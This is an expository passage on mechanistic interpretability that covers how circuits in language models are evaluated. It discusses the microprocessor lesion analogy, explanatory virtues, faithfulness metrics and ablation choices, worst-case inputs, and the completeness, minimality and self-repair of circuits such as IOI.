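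*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg et al., 2025) warns against looking for a single correct way to divide a network into parts. Mechanisms can contain other mechanisms. For example, a neuron's firing is a simple activity in an account of a brain circuit, but it has its own mechanism, in which ion channels open and close. No level is more mechanistic than the others, and the paper recommends judging a decomposition by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention, not by how well it mirrors the network's "real" structure.

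This may seem to conflict with Ayonrinde and Jaburi, who argue that a network contains a unique explanation of its own behaviour. Some of the conflict disappears if we distinguish levels of explanation, as with the two accounts of addition in GPT-J. But accepting explanations at different levels gives us no reason to accept two inconsistent accounts of the same components, even if both are useful.

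Williams and colleagues also defend studying behaviour. Edge cases and patterns of error can narrow down which algorithm a system uses, and a part's role becomes clear only from what it contributes to the whole. A well-known neuroscience experiment illustrates how hard it can be to learn about the algorithm from a record of the parts.

### Could a neuroscientist understand a microprocessor?

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied standard neuroscience methods to the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I. Engineers understand this processor at every level, so Jonas and Kording could compare the methods' findings with how the processor actually works.

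An earlier project had dissolved the chip's casing in hot acid, photographed the silicon through a microscope and reconstructed the connections among its 3,510 main transistors. The resulting simulation could run real games and output the state of every transistor and wire. Jonas and Kording treated *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall* as the chip's behaviours. They simulated the first ten seconds of each game, in which it started up but nobody played it.

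Neuroscientists have long learned about the brain from lesions, or injuries to particular areas. To imitate a lesion, Jonas and Kording forced one transistor permanently on and checked whether the system still drew the first frame of each game. They repeated this for every transistor. All three games still started after 1,565 of the lesions, and none did after 1,560. Another 200 lesions stopped two games, and 186 stopped only one. A neuroscientist with no knowledge of the chip might conclude that those 186 included "*Donkey Kong* transistors". Jonas and Kording call this finding "grossly misleading", because the transistors carry out simple functions such as adding binary digits, and one game happens to depend on a particular transistor while the others don't.

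Their other analyses also found patterns, many of them similar to patterns in brain data.

| Analysis | What it returned | What engineers know |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting transistors by their connections | Several apparent types | The chip has one physical type of transistor |
| Comparing each transistor's activity with the brightness of the latest pixel | Strong "tuning" to brightness in a few transistors | The tuned transistors that Jonas and Kording examined are not directly related to pixel brightness |
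| Correlating the activity of 64 transistors | Weak correlations between pairs, strong ones across the group | Very simple interactions can produce this pattern |
| Averaging activity over regions of the chip | Distinct rhythms in different regions | The rhythms are by-products of the computation |
| Testing whether one region's past activity helps to predict another's (Granger causality) | The registers, which store numbers in use, influence the accumulator, which holds results; in *Pitfall*, no influence the other way | The influence runs both ways |
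| Reducing the activity of all transistors to six components | Components that follow the clock and the read-write signal | Both signals are real but reveal little about how the chip processes information |

Jonas and Kording could say what was missing because they knew what a good answer would look like. The processor fetches an instruction from memory and decodes it. The decoded signals switch on parts such as the arithmetic unit, which may add two stored numbers and save the result. The arithmetic unit contains adders, which are built from logic gates, each made of a few transistors. Many computer science students learn this hierarchy, but none of the analyses recovered it, even with perfect data about every part. Jonas and Kording therefore concluded that the analyses fell well short of a satisfying understanding.

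Some of the failure came from the design of the experiment. Jonas and Kording say they would have learned more from lesions if they had been able to control which code the processor ran, for example by making it repeat one arithmetic operation. They also say better theories would have helped, because someone who knows that processors contain adders can look for one.

### From transistors to attention heads

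A researcher who ablates attention heads one at a time and records which tasks fail is doing much the same experiment. If removing a head disrupts IOI but leaves two other tasks intact, the head may still do something general, such as detecting repeated words, that only IOI requires of the three tasks. The result therefore doesn't show that the head is specific to IOI. A longer list of such heads would not reveal the algorithm, just as a complete list of lesions did not reveal the adders.

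The analogy is imperfect, and some of the differences favour the interpretability researcher. Forcing a transistor on shows only that the chip fails without that transistor's normal behaviour. Activation patching can swap one piece of information for another while leaving most of the prompt unchanged, so it comes closer to isolating a single computation, which Jonas and Kording wished they could do. Wang and colleagues used it to separate the position signal from the name signal. Also, a transistor only switches on or off, whereas transformer heads read from and write to a space that researchers can partly translate into words.

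Other differences make transformers harder to understand. The chip's designers built it from modules with known functions, and their engineering documents can be used to check an explanation. Training might produce a network with no comparable modules, and no equivalent documents exist for it. The chip also has little redundancy when it starts a game: 1,946 of its transistors (55%) are each essential to at least one of the three games. In GPT-2 small, Backup Name Movers take over when researchers ablate the Name Movers, so a head can matter in normal operation even if removing it seems to do nothing.

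The microprocessor study is therefore evidence against inferring a component's function from the tasks that fail without it, but much weaker evidence against circuit work that tests a stated algorithm with controlled changes.

### The virtues of a good explanation

*Evaluating Explanations* compares rival accounts by their explanatory virtues, which Ayonrinde and Jaburi define as properties that make an explanation more likely to be true. An account must first meet their four conditions on a mechanistic explanation, and the virtues then help to rank the accounts that do. These are the most relevant ones for circuits:

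- Accuracy is the probability that the explanation gives to the data it was built from, and fruitfulness is the probability it gives to data that became available later.
- Simplicity can mean the number of entities in an explanation, the length of its description or the length of the shortest program that generates it.
- Co-explanation is how much better an explanation accounts for observations together than one at a time. Unification is the amount of co-explanation to expect before seeing the data.
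- An explanation is hard to vary if no small edit improves the logarithm of its accuracy by more than it adds in complexity.
- A nomological explanation appeals to general laws or principles about neural networks.

Whether a circuit counts as simple can depend on how simplicity is measured. The attention part of the IOI circuit is small if we count entities, since it has 26 heads. But each head in GPT-2 small has nearly 200,000 weights, so a full description of the 26 would contain more than five million numbers. The circuit is simple for a reader only if a statement like "this head copies the name it attends to" can replace the weights.

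Co-explanation has a formula:

co-explanation = log [P(all observations | E) / product of P(each observation | E)]

Suppose an explanation E claims that two tasks use the same head. Under E, ablating the head has a 1/2 chance of doing enough damage to make both tasks fail and a 1/2 chance of leaving both intact. If both fail, this joint result had probability 1/2 under E, while the product of the separate probabilities is 1/4. The ratio is 2, so E scores one bit (log base 2). An explanation with two independent circuits would score zero. The measure can't distinguish a unified mechanism from a lookup table if both predict every observation with certainty, because every probability in the formula is then 1 and both score zero. They have to be compared on simplicity instead.

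Ayonrinde and Jaburi rate circuit methods highly for accuracy and falsifiability, moderately for simplicity, and poorly for fruitfulness, unification, co-explanation and general laws. Researchers typically explain one task at a time and give no extra credit when explanations of related tasks share components. Induction heads are a partial exception, because there is evidence that models use them for many tasks. The ratings are judgements made with a rubric rather than measurements, but they reflect a real difference between a collection of circuits and a theory of a model.

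These virtues may not all be evidence that an account is true. De Regt values many of the same qualities, including simplicity and unification, because they help scientists use a theory. If he is right, a simple account of a circuit may be easier to use but no more likely to be true. There is no reason to expect training to favour algorithms that people find simple, so researchers can use these virtues to choose which account to test next, but not as a substitute for testing it.

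### Explanations too long to follow

Even the best explanation of a large model may be too long for anyone to read. Ayonrinde and Jaburi acknowledge that mechanistic interpretability depends on the Principle of Explanatory Optimism, the conjecture that people can understand the algorithms that networks learn when they generalise. They argue that the project cannot succeed if the conjecture is false. The conjecture does not cover answers that a model has memorised.

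Suppose an AI system writes a million-page account of how a model works, and extensive checks show that the account is accurate. A person could then know that a correct explanation exists without grasping it. People are in a similar position with the theorem that four colours are enough for any flat map. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976, using a computer to check more than a thousand cases, so people can know from the proof that the theorem is true without being able to survey the reasons. On Strevens's view, the person with the million-page account wouldn't understand the model, because they don't grasp the explanation. They would also lack the abilities Hills requires, and Khalifa could credit them with very little understanding, because they know that an explanation exists but don't know its content.

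A person who can only ask the AI system what would happen under various changes, and pass on its answers, has gained no understanding of the model from the system's explanation.

A long explanation can still give understanding. Students understand the MOS 6502 processor without keeping all 3,510 transistors in mind, because each level of the hierarchy has a short, accurate description and they can look inside any part when they need to. A million-page account of a model organised in this way could let a person understand the whole and, on request, any part. Its summaries would have to be true of the model as well as easy to read. If the model's computation has no accurate short summary at any level, a person could still understand pieces of it, but not the whole.

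### Understanding by degrees

Understanding comes in degrees, and Petri Ylikoski suggests a way to measure it in *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding* (2009). Other things being equal, people understand a phenomenon better if they can anticipate what would happen in a wider range of circumstances and more precisely. He adds that scientists must also be able to explain what they know, because someone can have a practised feel for a system that they can't put into words.

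Combined with the requirement of truth, this gives a definition that applies to circuits:

A person understands a behaviour of a model to the extent that they can predict what would happen if things were different, and explain why, without running the model. Their predictions and explanations must come from a true account of how the model produces the behaviour.

An explanation counts as true here if its omissions and distortions don't change the answers to the questions at hand. Understanding can grow in range, from the original prompts to new inputs and changes inside the model. It can also grow in precision, from the direction of an effect to its size. If one person has greater range and another has greater precision, neither understands more overall.

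Someone who has only the list of 26 heads in the IOI circuit can say which parts to ablate to disrupt the behaviour, but not what each part contributes. Someone who also knows what the heads do can predict that reversing the position signal from the S-Inhibition heads will reduce the model's preference for the right answer more than reversing the name signal, and with Wang and colleagues' formula they can estimate by how much. They still could not say what would happen if an MLP block computed something else.

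## Faithfulness: whether the circuit alone reproduces the behaviour

A circuit can help someone understand a model only if it describes the model accurately. To test this, researchers usually ablate everything outside the circuit, run what is left and compare its output with the intact model's. The faithfulness score measures how closely the two match. The strength of this evidence depends on how researchers compare the outputs, what they substitute for the ablated parts and which inputs they use.

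### The score

A common version of the score, used in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026), is

faithfulness score = (C − B) / (M − B)

Here M is the intact model's average result on some measure, such as the logit difference. C is the average with everything outside the circuit ablated, and B is the baseline, the average with the circuit ablated too. A score of 0 means the circuit does no better than the fully ablated model, and a score of 1 means its average matches the intact model's.

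Suppose the logit difference averages 4.0 in the intact model, 3.3 in the circuit and 0.5 with everything ablated. The score is (3.3 − 0.5) / (4.0 − 0.5), or 80%. Without subtracting the baseline, it would be 3.3 / 4.0, or 82.5%, but an empty circuit would score 12.5% instead of 0%.

Wang and colleagues didn't subtract a baseline when they calculated the IOI circuit's score of 87%, which reflects a shortfall of 0.46 in the logit difference. Subtracting one would probably have changed the score little. With every attention head ablated, no information about the names in a particular sentence can reach its last token, so the logit difference should average about zero.

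Scores can exceed 1 (100%) because some components work against the behaviour. If the invented circuit above left out heads that normally reduce the logit difference, that difference might rise to 4.7, giving a score of 1.2. This is as far from the intact model's score as 0.8 is. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) reports a score of 3.48 for a circuit in Pythia-70M, a small language model, on one type of ambiguous sentence. The score moved slowly and unevenly back towards 1 as the researchers added more features to the circuit.

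Leaving out real parts of a mechanism can bring the score closer to 1. Wang and colleagues also tested a smaller circuit of 13 heads, without the Negative or Backup Name Movers. Its logit difference was 0.1 away from the intact model's, closer than the full 26-head circuit's, even though path patching had shown that the negative heads affect the output.

Circuits of different sizes are hard to compare by a single score, since a larger circuit has more to work with. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, therefore measures the score f(k) at several sizes, where k is the fraction of the model's edges in the circuit, and summarises the curve in two ways:

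- The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve, ∫ f(k) dk from 0 to 1. Higher is better.
- The integrated circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and 1, ∫ |1 − f(k)| dk. Zero is best.

If the score were 0.5 over half the range of sizes and 1.5 over the other half, CPR would be 1, the same as for a perfect match at every size, but CMD would be 0.5. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), a report on a competition that used the benchmark, suggests using CPR to find components that help the model do a task well, and CMD to explain the whole algorithm, including when the behaviour is undesirable.

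*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) objects that CMD penalises methods for correctly finding components with negative effects. Such components have large effects, so a good method adds them early, and the small circuits that contain them score badly. This is a fair objection to using CMD to rank search methods. But a small circuit dominated by heads with negative effects does behave unlike the model, so its bad score is correct as a measure of faithfulness.

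### Comparing the outputs

The logit difference compares only two tokens. Suppose an intact model gives "Mary" a probability of 60%, "the" 38% and "John" 2%, while a circuit gives them 30%, 69% and 1%. In both cases "Mary" is 30 times as probable as "John", so the logit difference is the same and the circuit scores 100%, even though its most likely next word is "the" instead of "Mary".

Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares the whole distribution. For one input it is

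KL = sum over all tokens of p(token) × ln [p(token) / q(token)]

where p is the intact model's probability and q is the circuit's. It is 0 when the two distributions are identical and has no upper limit. In the example it is about 0.20. A circuit that is too confident in the right answer also gets a worse KL, so overshooting cannot pass for success.

Answer agreement is the share of inputs on which the circuit and the intact model have the same top answer, whether or not that answer is correct. In the example, they disagree. This measure is easy to interpret but coarse, because a tiny change in probability can change the top answer when two answers are nearly tied, while a fall in the top answer's probability from 95% to 40% may leave it on top.

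Whichever measure researchers choose, an average can hide failures on single inputs. If the intact model's logit difference is 4 on each of two sentences and the circuit's is 8 on one and 0 on the other, the averages match even though the circuit is wrong on both. The score also depends on whether researchers average before or after computing percentages. If the intact model's logit differences are 4.0 and 0.1 and the circuit's are 3.2 and 1.0, averaging first gives 2.1 / 2.05, or 102%. Computing a percentage for each sentence first gives 80% and 1,000%, with an average of 540%.

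Both problems affect the IOI circuit. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, found that a few sentences had faithfulness scores in the tens of thousands of percent, and that scores for the middle half of the sentences varied by up to 50 percentage points. They concluded that the circuit matches the model on average but not on many individual inputs, and recommended reporting the worst case as well as the average.

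### What the test leaves in place

An ablated component still passes a value to the rest of the model, and that value can help the circuit. Miller and colleagues give an example from a tiny transformer compiled from a known program. At each position, the program outputs the proportion of tokens so far that are "x". One edge in the model carries only the position of each token, which is the same for every input. Zero ablation destroys this information, so the circuit has to include the edge, but resampling replaces it with an identical copy from another input, so the circuit works without the edge. An earlier study had counted the edge as part of the correct circuit and marked down three search methods, which used or approximated resampling, for missing it. One of the three, ACDC, already ablated edges. Miller and colleagues adapted the other two, which had worked on whole components, to work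 on edges and removed the position edge from the answer key. All three methods then recovered the circuit perfectly.

The same choice arises in IOI. Mean ablation over sentences with three different names preserves the information that a name should come next, so it tests only how the model picks the name. Researchers would have to use zero ablation if they also wanted the circuit to include the parts that make the model output a name at all. Miller and colleagues conclude that a set of prompts doesn't define a task by itself, because what the circuit has to do also depends on the ablation.

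Resampling can also push the output towards a wrong answer. Miller and colleagues tested a proposed circuit for how Pythia-2.8B recalls whether an athlete plays football, basketball or baseball. When they mean-ablated the whole model, it chose the right sport about a third of the time, which is chance. When they instead resampled activations from a prompt about an athlete in a different sport, both the fully ablated model and the circuit were right 0% of the time. The original study aimed to find where the model recalls the fact and did not claim a complete circuit, so this result doesn't refute it.

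Researchers must also decide which edges to keep when they test a circuit. Makou and colleagues distinguish source-level evaluation, which keeps every outgoing edge of any component that is the source of at least one selected edge, from edge-level evaluation, which keeps only the selected edges. In GPT-2 small, head 9.9 has 76 outgoing edges if we count query, key and value inputs separately. If a circuit selects only the edge from this head to the output, a source-level test keeps the other 75 as well, so the circuit being tested is much larger than the one selected. Makou and colleagues measured accuracies up to 85 percentage points higher with source-level than with edge-level evaluation.

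Checking that a circuit shares components with an accepted circuit is a poor substitute for testing its faithfulness, which also depends heavily on the selected edges. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) describes a circuit found by edge attribution patching that contained at least 90% of the components in the hand-found IOI circuit but scored 0% on faithfulness. A similar circuit for Greater-Than, the task of completing "The war lasted from the year 1732 to 17" with a later year, scored 51%.

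Miller and colleagues list six choices in an ablation test: the size of the units, whether to ablate components, edges or whole paths, the replacement value, the token positions, the direction of patching, and whether to ablate the circuit or everything else. They compared seven earlier studies and found that no two made all six choices the same way. They then varied how the IOI circuit was tested, including the inputs and the averaging method.

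| Change to the test | Effect on the IOI circuit's score |
|---|---|
| Ablate edges instead of whole heads | Substantially higher |
| Use resampling instead of mean ablation | Lower, though the difference was statistically significant only for whole heads |
| Ablate at every token position instead of only those the circuit specifies | Lower |
| Use sentences in which the right name comes second instead of first | Higher |
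| Average over more sentences when computing the mean for ablation | Higher |
| Compute a percentage for each sentence before averaging | Substantially higher |

The version closest to what Wang and colleagues claimed, with specific edges at specific positions, had a median score well over 100%. The stricter edge-level test gave the higher score here, whereas Makou and colleagues found that source-level evaluation inflates accuracy. The two results are compatible because extra edges can carry signals that either help or hinder the right answer. The 87% depends on both the circuit and the test, and a different test might have led Wang and colleagues to include different edges.

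One practical response is to report several measures. Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026) note in *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* that changing the type of ablation can reverse the ranking of discovery methods, so they built software that runs several checks.

### Searching for the worst cases

Safety-critical uses would need a circuit to reproduce the model's behaviour on every relevant input. In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) looked for the inputs on which published circuits do worst. They tested IOI, Greater-Than and Docstring, a task in which a four-layer model predicts the next parameter name in a Python function's documentation. For each task, they paired each of 1,000 prompts with each of 1,000 donor prompts, which supply the replacement activations in resampling, and computed the KL divergence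 between the circuit's output and the full model's for all million pairs.

Earlier tests matched each prompt with a similar donor. In IOI, for example, the donor sentence had the same place and object and differed only in the names. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso paired prompts with donors freely, on the grounds that Wang and colleagues' account gives the place and object no role. They also tested matched pairs.

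| Circuit | Free donors: mean KL | Free donors: highest KL | Matched donors: mean KL | Matched donors: highest KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 5.15 | 14.64 | 0.59 | 8.83 |
| Docstring | 3.91 | 12.07 | 1.38 | 9.97 |
| Greater-Than | 2.09 | 5.31 | 0.08 | 0.60 |

In the worst IOI case, Sean and Tiffany go to the house, and Sean gives a basketball to someone. The intact model's top answer is "Tiffany", but the circuit's is "them". In the donor sentence, Samuel and Adam go to the garden and Daniel gives a drink, so "them" would be a natural ending. This suggests that parts outside the circuit carried the donor's answer to the output.

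The matched results are harder to dismiss than those from free mixing, which a defender of the circuit could call unfair because it disturbs more than the choice between two names. One matched example uses an ordinary sentence in which Stephen and Jacob had fun at the house and Jacob gave a necklace to somebody. The intact model gives "Stephen" a higher probability than "Jacob", but the circuit makes "Jacob" at least 800 times as probable as "Stephen", and the KL divergence is 7.07.

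Many of the worst IOI cases involve a kiss or a necklace, and uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso speculate that parts of the model outside the circuit become active in romantic contexts. This can be at most a partial explanation, because a basketball also appears in several of the worst cases, and the dataset has only eight objects. The Greater-Than circuit did much better. Even in its ten worst cases with free donors, its top answer matched the model's. Those cases paired a late starting year, which few endings can follow, with a donor whose early starting year allowed almost any ending, so a large divergence was predictable.

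Random sampling can show how common failures are but can't rule out rare ones. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso prove that, with about 1,050 independent samples, there is a 95% probability that the sample's 99.5th percentile is at least as high as the true 99th percentile. This result doesn't limit how bad the remaining 1% might be.

### When the score prefers the worse circuit

The tests so far concern one circuit at a time, but researchers also use the faithfulness score to choose among circuits, and search methods often optimise it directly. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, asked whether the higher-scoring of two equal-sized circuits is the better one. Matching the size matters because a smaller circuit might do worse simply by having fewer parts.

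They gave each circuit two numbers. F is its faithfulness score on 100 validation prompts, calculated as the negative of the average KL divergence, so that higher is better. Q is its performance on 100 other prompts, measured as agreement with the intact model's answers. For Greater-Than, Q is instead the share of answers that give a later year. Researchers could vary the ablation used for F, but Q always came from resampling with the same three donors per prompt. For a better circuit B and a worse circuit W, the score misranks the pair when

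Q(B) > Q(W) but F(W) > F(B)

Geng and colleagues first made circuits without a search method, by swapping some parts of an accepted circuit for parts outside it. On four tasks in pretrained models (IOI, Greater-Than, Docstring and completing acronyms), F with resampling misranked 4.4% to 7.8% of pairs of edited circuits. For Greater-Than, F misranked 4.4% of pairs with resampling but 53.4% with zero ablation, which is worse than chance. The circuits it wrongly ranked higher had a Q about 26 percentage points lower on average. Zero ablation wasn't the worst choice for IOI, though, where it misranked 19.5% of pairs and mean ablation misranked 24.7%.

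They then ran four discovery methods 30 times on each task: edge attribution patching (EAP), a variant that averages the gradient over several points between the corrupted and clean inputs (EAP-IG), ACDC, and a method that learns a mask over edges (Edge-SP). They compared pairs of different circuits that the same method found on the same task.

| Method | Misranked, resampling | Misranked, mean ablation | Misranked, zero ablation | Average loss in Q, resampling |
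|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9% | 23.1% | 44.1% | 1.82 points |
| EAP-IG | 24.4% | 46.2% | 37.6% | 1.10 points |
| ACDC | 20.6% | 25.2% | 39.9% | 0.87 points |
| Edge-SP | 13.2% | 18.8% | 42.9% | 1.96 points |

Changing the measure didn't remove the problem. With resampling, the overall rate for the four tasks was 18.0% for KL, 16.4% for the logit difference and 17.6% for a difference in probabilities. In 1,354 comparisons across the three ablations, the worse circuit scored better on all three measures, although the loss reached five points in only 144 of them.

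Geng and colleagues attribute the misrankings to context distortion. Ablation changes the inputs to the circuit's own components, so a circuit can score well because it works with the replacement signals rather than because it contains the right parts. To test this, they chose 100 misranked pairs that had a loss of at least half a point and were also reversed on the held-out prompts. They left both circuits unchanged but restored some of the intact model's signals on the excluded edges. They tried up to 50 sets of signals per pair on the validation prompts, then checked the successful ones on the held-out prompts. In 96 of the 100 cases, at least one set corrected the ranking on both groups of prompts.

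How serious these results are depends on Q. Running a circuit by itself requires deciding what the rest of the model should supply, so the held-out measure is also the result of an intervention. When F uses resampling too, the two numbers differ only in the prompts and in how they compare outputs. Some of the 13.2% to 24.4% must arise because KL and answer agreement measure different things, and some may be chance. The average losses are below two points. On a task with one answer per prompt, 100 prompts and three donors give 300 answers, so one point is three answers.

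The losses can be much larger with zero or mean ablation, but that compares one intervention with another. A circuit might do well under resampling and badly under zero ablation because it relies on a constant signal, as in the model that counts "x". If Geng and colleagues had based Q on zero ablation, resampling would have been the method that misranked circuits. To support their choice, they report that the accepted IOI circuit has a Q of 99%, that circuits planted in ten artificial models have between 97% and 100%, and that Q generally falls as more of the accepted circuit is swapped out. The Docstring circuit is less reassuring, because its Q is only 34%, and the circuits that ACDC found for the task average 36%.

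The restoration experiment has a similar limit. If researchers restored every missing signal, both circuits would reproduce the intact model exactly and tie, so repairs that restore most of the signals are weak evidence. In 60 cases, however, restoring about 5% of the groups of signals was enough. This is good evidence that the ranking depends on a few replaced inputs, but it doesn't show which circuit is closer to the model's mechanism. Geng and colleagues acknowledge that restored signals may supply information the circuit couldn't compute, and that a circuit can match the model's answers without containing its mechanism.

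### What a high score supports

A high faithfulness score supports the claim that the circuit is sufficient to bring the chosen measure close to the intact model's, on inputs like those tested and with the rest of the model held at the chosen replacement values. This is worth knowing if the circuit is small, since the whole model, treated as a circuit, always scores 1.

The faithfulness score doesn't show that the intact model depends on the circuit. *Slaying the Hydra* (2026) points out that other components may compensate when researchers remove the circuit, as the Backup Name Movers do in IOI. The score is also weaker evidence when the circuit search optimised for it. *MechRL* (2026), which trains software agents to find circuits, warns that a high score can be an artefact of the reward, and adds checks such as ablating the circuit and comparing it with a random circuit of the same size.

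A low score is ambiguous too. The circuit may lack an important part, or it may have the right parts but fail because the ablation removed a signal they normally rely on. Restoring signals a few at a time, as Geng and colleagues did, can help find the missing input. Researchers can then decide whether its source belongs in the circuit.

No version of the faithfulness score tests whether the descriptions of a circuit's components are correct. If Wang and colleagues had swapped their descriptions of the Name Movers and the S-Inhibition heads, the IOI circuit would still have scored 87%.

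## Necessity, completeness, minimality and specificity

A circuit can have a high faithfulness score and still lack one or more of four separate properties: necessity (the model depends on the circuit), completeness (the circuit leaves nothing out), minimality (it has no unnecessary components), and specificity (what it does is particular to the task).

Wang and colleagues describe a toy model with two copies of a mechanism, A and B, which run side by side. The model gives the right answer if either copy works.

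| Property | Requirement | A faithful circuit that lacks it |
|---|---|---|
| Necessity | The model does the task much worse without the circuit | A alone, because B still produces the answer when A is gone |
| Completeness | The circuit leaves out nothing that the intact model uses for the behaviour | A alone, because the model also runs B |
| Minimality | The circuit contains nothing that the behaviour can do without | The whole model |
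| Specificity | The circuit matters for its own task more than for unrelated tasks | A circuit made of parts that every task needs |

### The tests of the IOI circuit

To test completeness, Wang and colleagues removed the same heads from the circuit and from the whole model, then compared the two. Let M be the model, C the circuit and K any subset of C. F is the average logit difference with the stated heads running and the others mean-ablated, and "C \ K" means C without K. Then

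incompleteness score = |F(C \ K) − F(M \ K)|

A complete circuit should have a small score for every K. If K is empty, the score is the ordinary gap between circuit and model, which is 0.46 for IOI. In the toy case, suppose the logit difference is 4 when either copy works and 0 when neither does. If the proposed circuit is A, setting K to all of A leaves an empty circuit and a model that still has B, so the score is |0 − 4| = 4.

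The 26 heads of the IOI circuit have about 67 million subsets, so Wang and colleagues tested a sample. They removed the same heads from the circuit and from the full model, and scored the gap between the two resulting logit differences. The scores were small for ten random sets and for each class of heads. A greedy search, which added one head at a time to make the score as large as possible, found sets with scores of up to 3.09, or 87% of the intact model's logit difference. (The circuit's faithfulness score is also 87%, by coincidence.) When one of those sets is removed, heads outside the published circuit have a large effect on the model's logit difference. The sets mixed heads from several classes, and Wang and colleagues could not say what they had in common.

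The 13-head circuit matched the model's output more closely than the full circuit did, but it did worse on completeness. Removing random sets of heads or whole classes of heads showed this difference, while the greedy search found similarly large incompleteness scores for both circuits.

Minimality needs a less obvious test. In the toy case, removing any one part of A does no harm while B is running, and the same is true of any part of B. A researcher who discarded every part that passed this check would end up with nothing. Wang and colleagues therefore required only that each part v should matter once some others are gone:

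minimality score = |F(C \ (K ∪ {v})) − F(C \ K)|

For each v, the researcher looks for a set K in the rest of the circuit that makes this score high. If K is B, removing a part of A lowers the logit difference from 4 to 0. For most IOI heads, Wang and colleagues used the other heads in the same class as K. Every head scored at least 1% of the intact logit difference, which is a low threshold because they could choose K to raise each head's score. Every head in the circuit therefore contributes something, but some contribute very little.

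### When other parts compensate

Wang and colleagues also ablated all three Name Movers at once. These heads write the answer in the intact model, yet the logit difference fell by only 5%. The researchers then used path patching in the ablated model to find the heads that had taken over this role, and named the eight strongest Backup Name Movers. Four of them behave much like Name Movers even in the intact model. Two attend equally to both names and copy both, one favours the first "John", and one seems to copy the subjects of clauses.

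Philosophers call this kind of case preemption. Suppose a guard shoots a prisoner, and a second guard would have fired a moment later if the first had not. The prisoner would have died anyway, so if we consider only what would have happened without the first shot, we would conclude that it was not a cause. One solution is to hold other facts as they actually were. The second guard did not fire, and if we hold that fixed, removing the first shot saves the prisoner. Joseph Halpern develops this idea in *Actual Causality* (2016), and Woodward's definition of a direct cause also holds all other variables fixed.

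Path patching does the same for attention heads by keeping the later heads at their original values, so the backups cannot compensate and the full loss appears at the output. Freezing does not help with the two copies in the toy case, because B was already producing the answer and still does when held at its original value. Researchers should therefore freeze the later components if they suspect a backup, but remove both copies together if they suspect a duplicate.

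In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) measured compensation in a seven-billion-parameter Google DeepMind language model, using 1,209 prompts about facts. They compared each layer's direct and total effects on the logit of the model's top answer. The direct effect is the change when the layer's output changes and everything else stays fixed, while the total effect is the change when later layers recompute. For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, although one would expect it to be at least as large because ablation can also break whatever depends on the layer.

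In one example, ablating attention layer 18 led layer 20 to contribute more to the answer. McGrath and colleagues named this the Hydra effect. They also found that late MLP blocks, which often lower the top answer's logit, lowered it less when an attention layer supporting that answer was ablated. At middle layers, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. Wang and colleagues had guessed that backups come from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network. DeepMind trained this model without dropout, so dropout cannot be the only cause.

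Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked for the effect with single heads and ordinary text. They define self-repair as

self-repair = change in the right token's logit − change in the head's direct effect

If a head directly adds 0.5 to the logit but ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is the difference, 0.3. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, in models of several families and sizes. The amount varied widely from token to token and sometimes exceeded the loss, so ablating a useful head raised the right answer's logit. No standard correction, such as scaling every result up by a fixed percentage, would recover a head's real contribution.

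Some of the repair needs no backup component. Layer normalisation divides the residual stream by a number proportional to its size, and ablating a head tends to shrink the stream. If S is the divisor before ablation and S′ the divisor after it, then

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

Suppose the original logit is 10, the head's direct effect falls by 0.5, and S/S′ is 1.02. The logit changes by 0.20 − 0.51 = −0.31, so a 2% change in scale offsets more than a third of the loss. Rushing and Nanda estimate that layer normalisation may account for 30% of self-repair. They also found that zero ablation can change the scale especially strongly.

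Compensation may be partly a side effect of the way many models normally run. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared what adjacent layers add to the residual stream in seven families of models. In five of them, each layer in roughly the first two-thirds of the network tended to reverse part of what the previous layer had written, and interventions showed that the size of the correction depends on that of the earlier contribution. If so, removing a layer's output also removes the correction it would have prompted, and the net loss is smaller than the direct effect suggests. The paper did not find these corrections in GPT-2, so they do not explain the Backup Name Movers.

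A small drop after ablation is therefore weak evidence that a component doesn't matter. Measuring the component's direct effect and checking which later components changed can show whether other components compensated for its loss.

### Statistical tests of six circuits

A researcher also has to decide how large a difference counts. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned the criteria into significance tests. They applied them to two circuits in transformers compiled from known programs, and to four that researchers had found by hand in trained models. There were three strict tests:

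- Equivalence: the circuit should outperform the model on about half of the inputs and do worse on the other half, within a margin of ten percentage points.
- Independence: once the circuit is ablated, the remaining model's performance on an input should be statistically unrelated to the intact model's.
- Minimality: removing any edge should change the circuit's result more than removing an edge from a random path added to the circuit. The threshold was set at 90% of such added edges.

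| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both compiled circuits | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Docstring | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| IOI | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-Than | Fail | Fail | Fail |

A circuit passes if the test finds no significant violation, which could also happen because there was too little data. Shi and colleagues did not study how often the equivalence and independence tests miss a real fault. The equivalence test is very strict, since a circuit that performed even slightly worse than the model on every input would fail it. The induction and Docstring circuits, which did better, come from small toy models.

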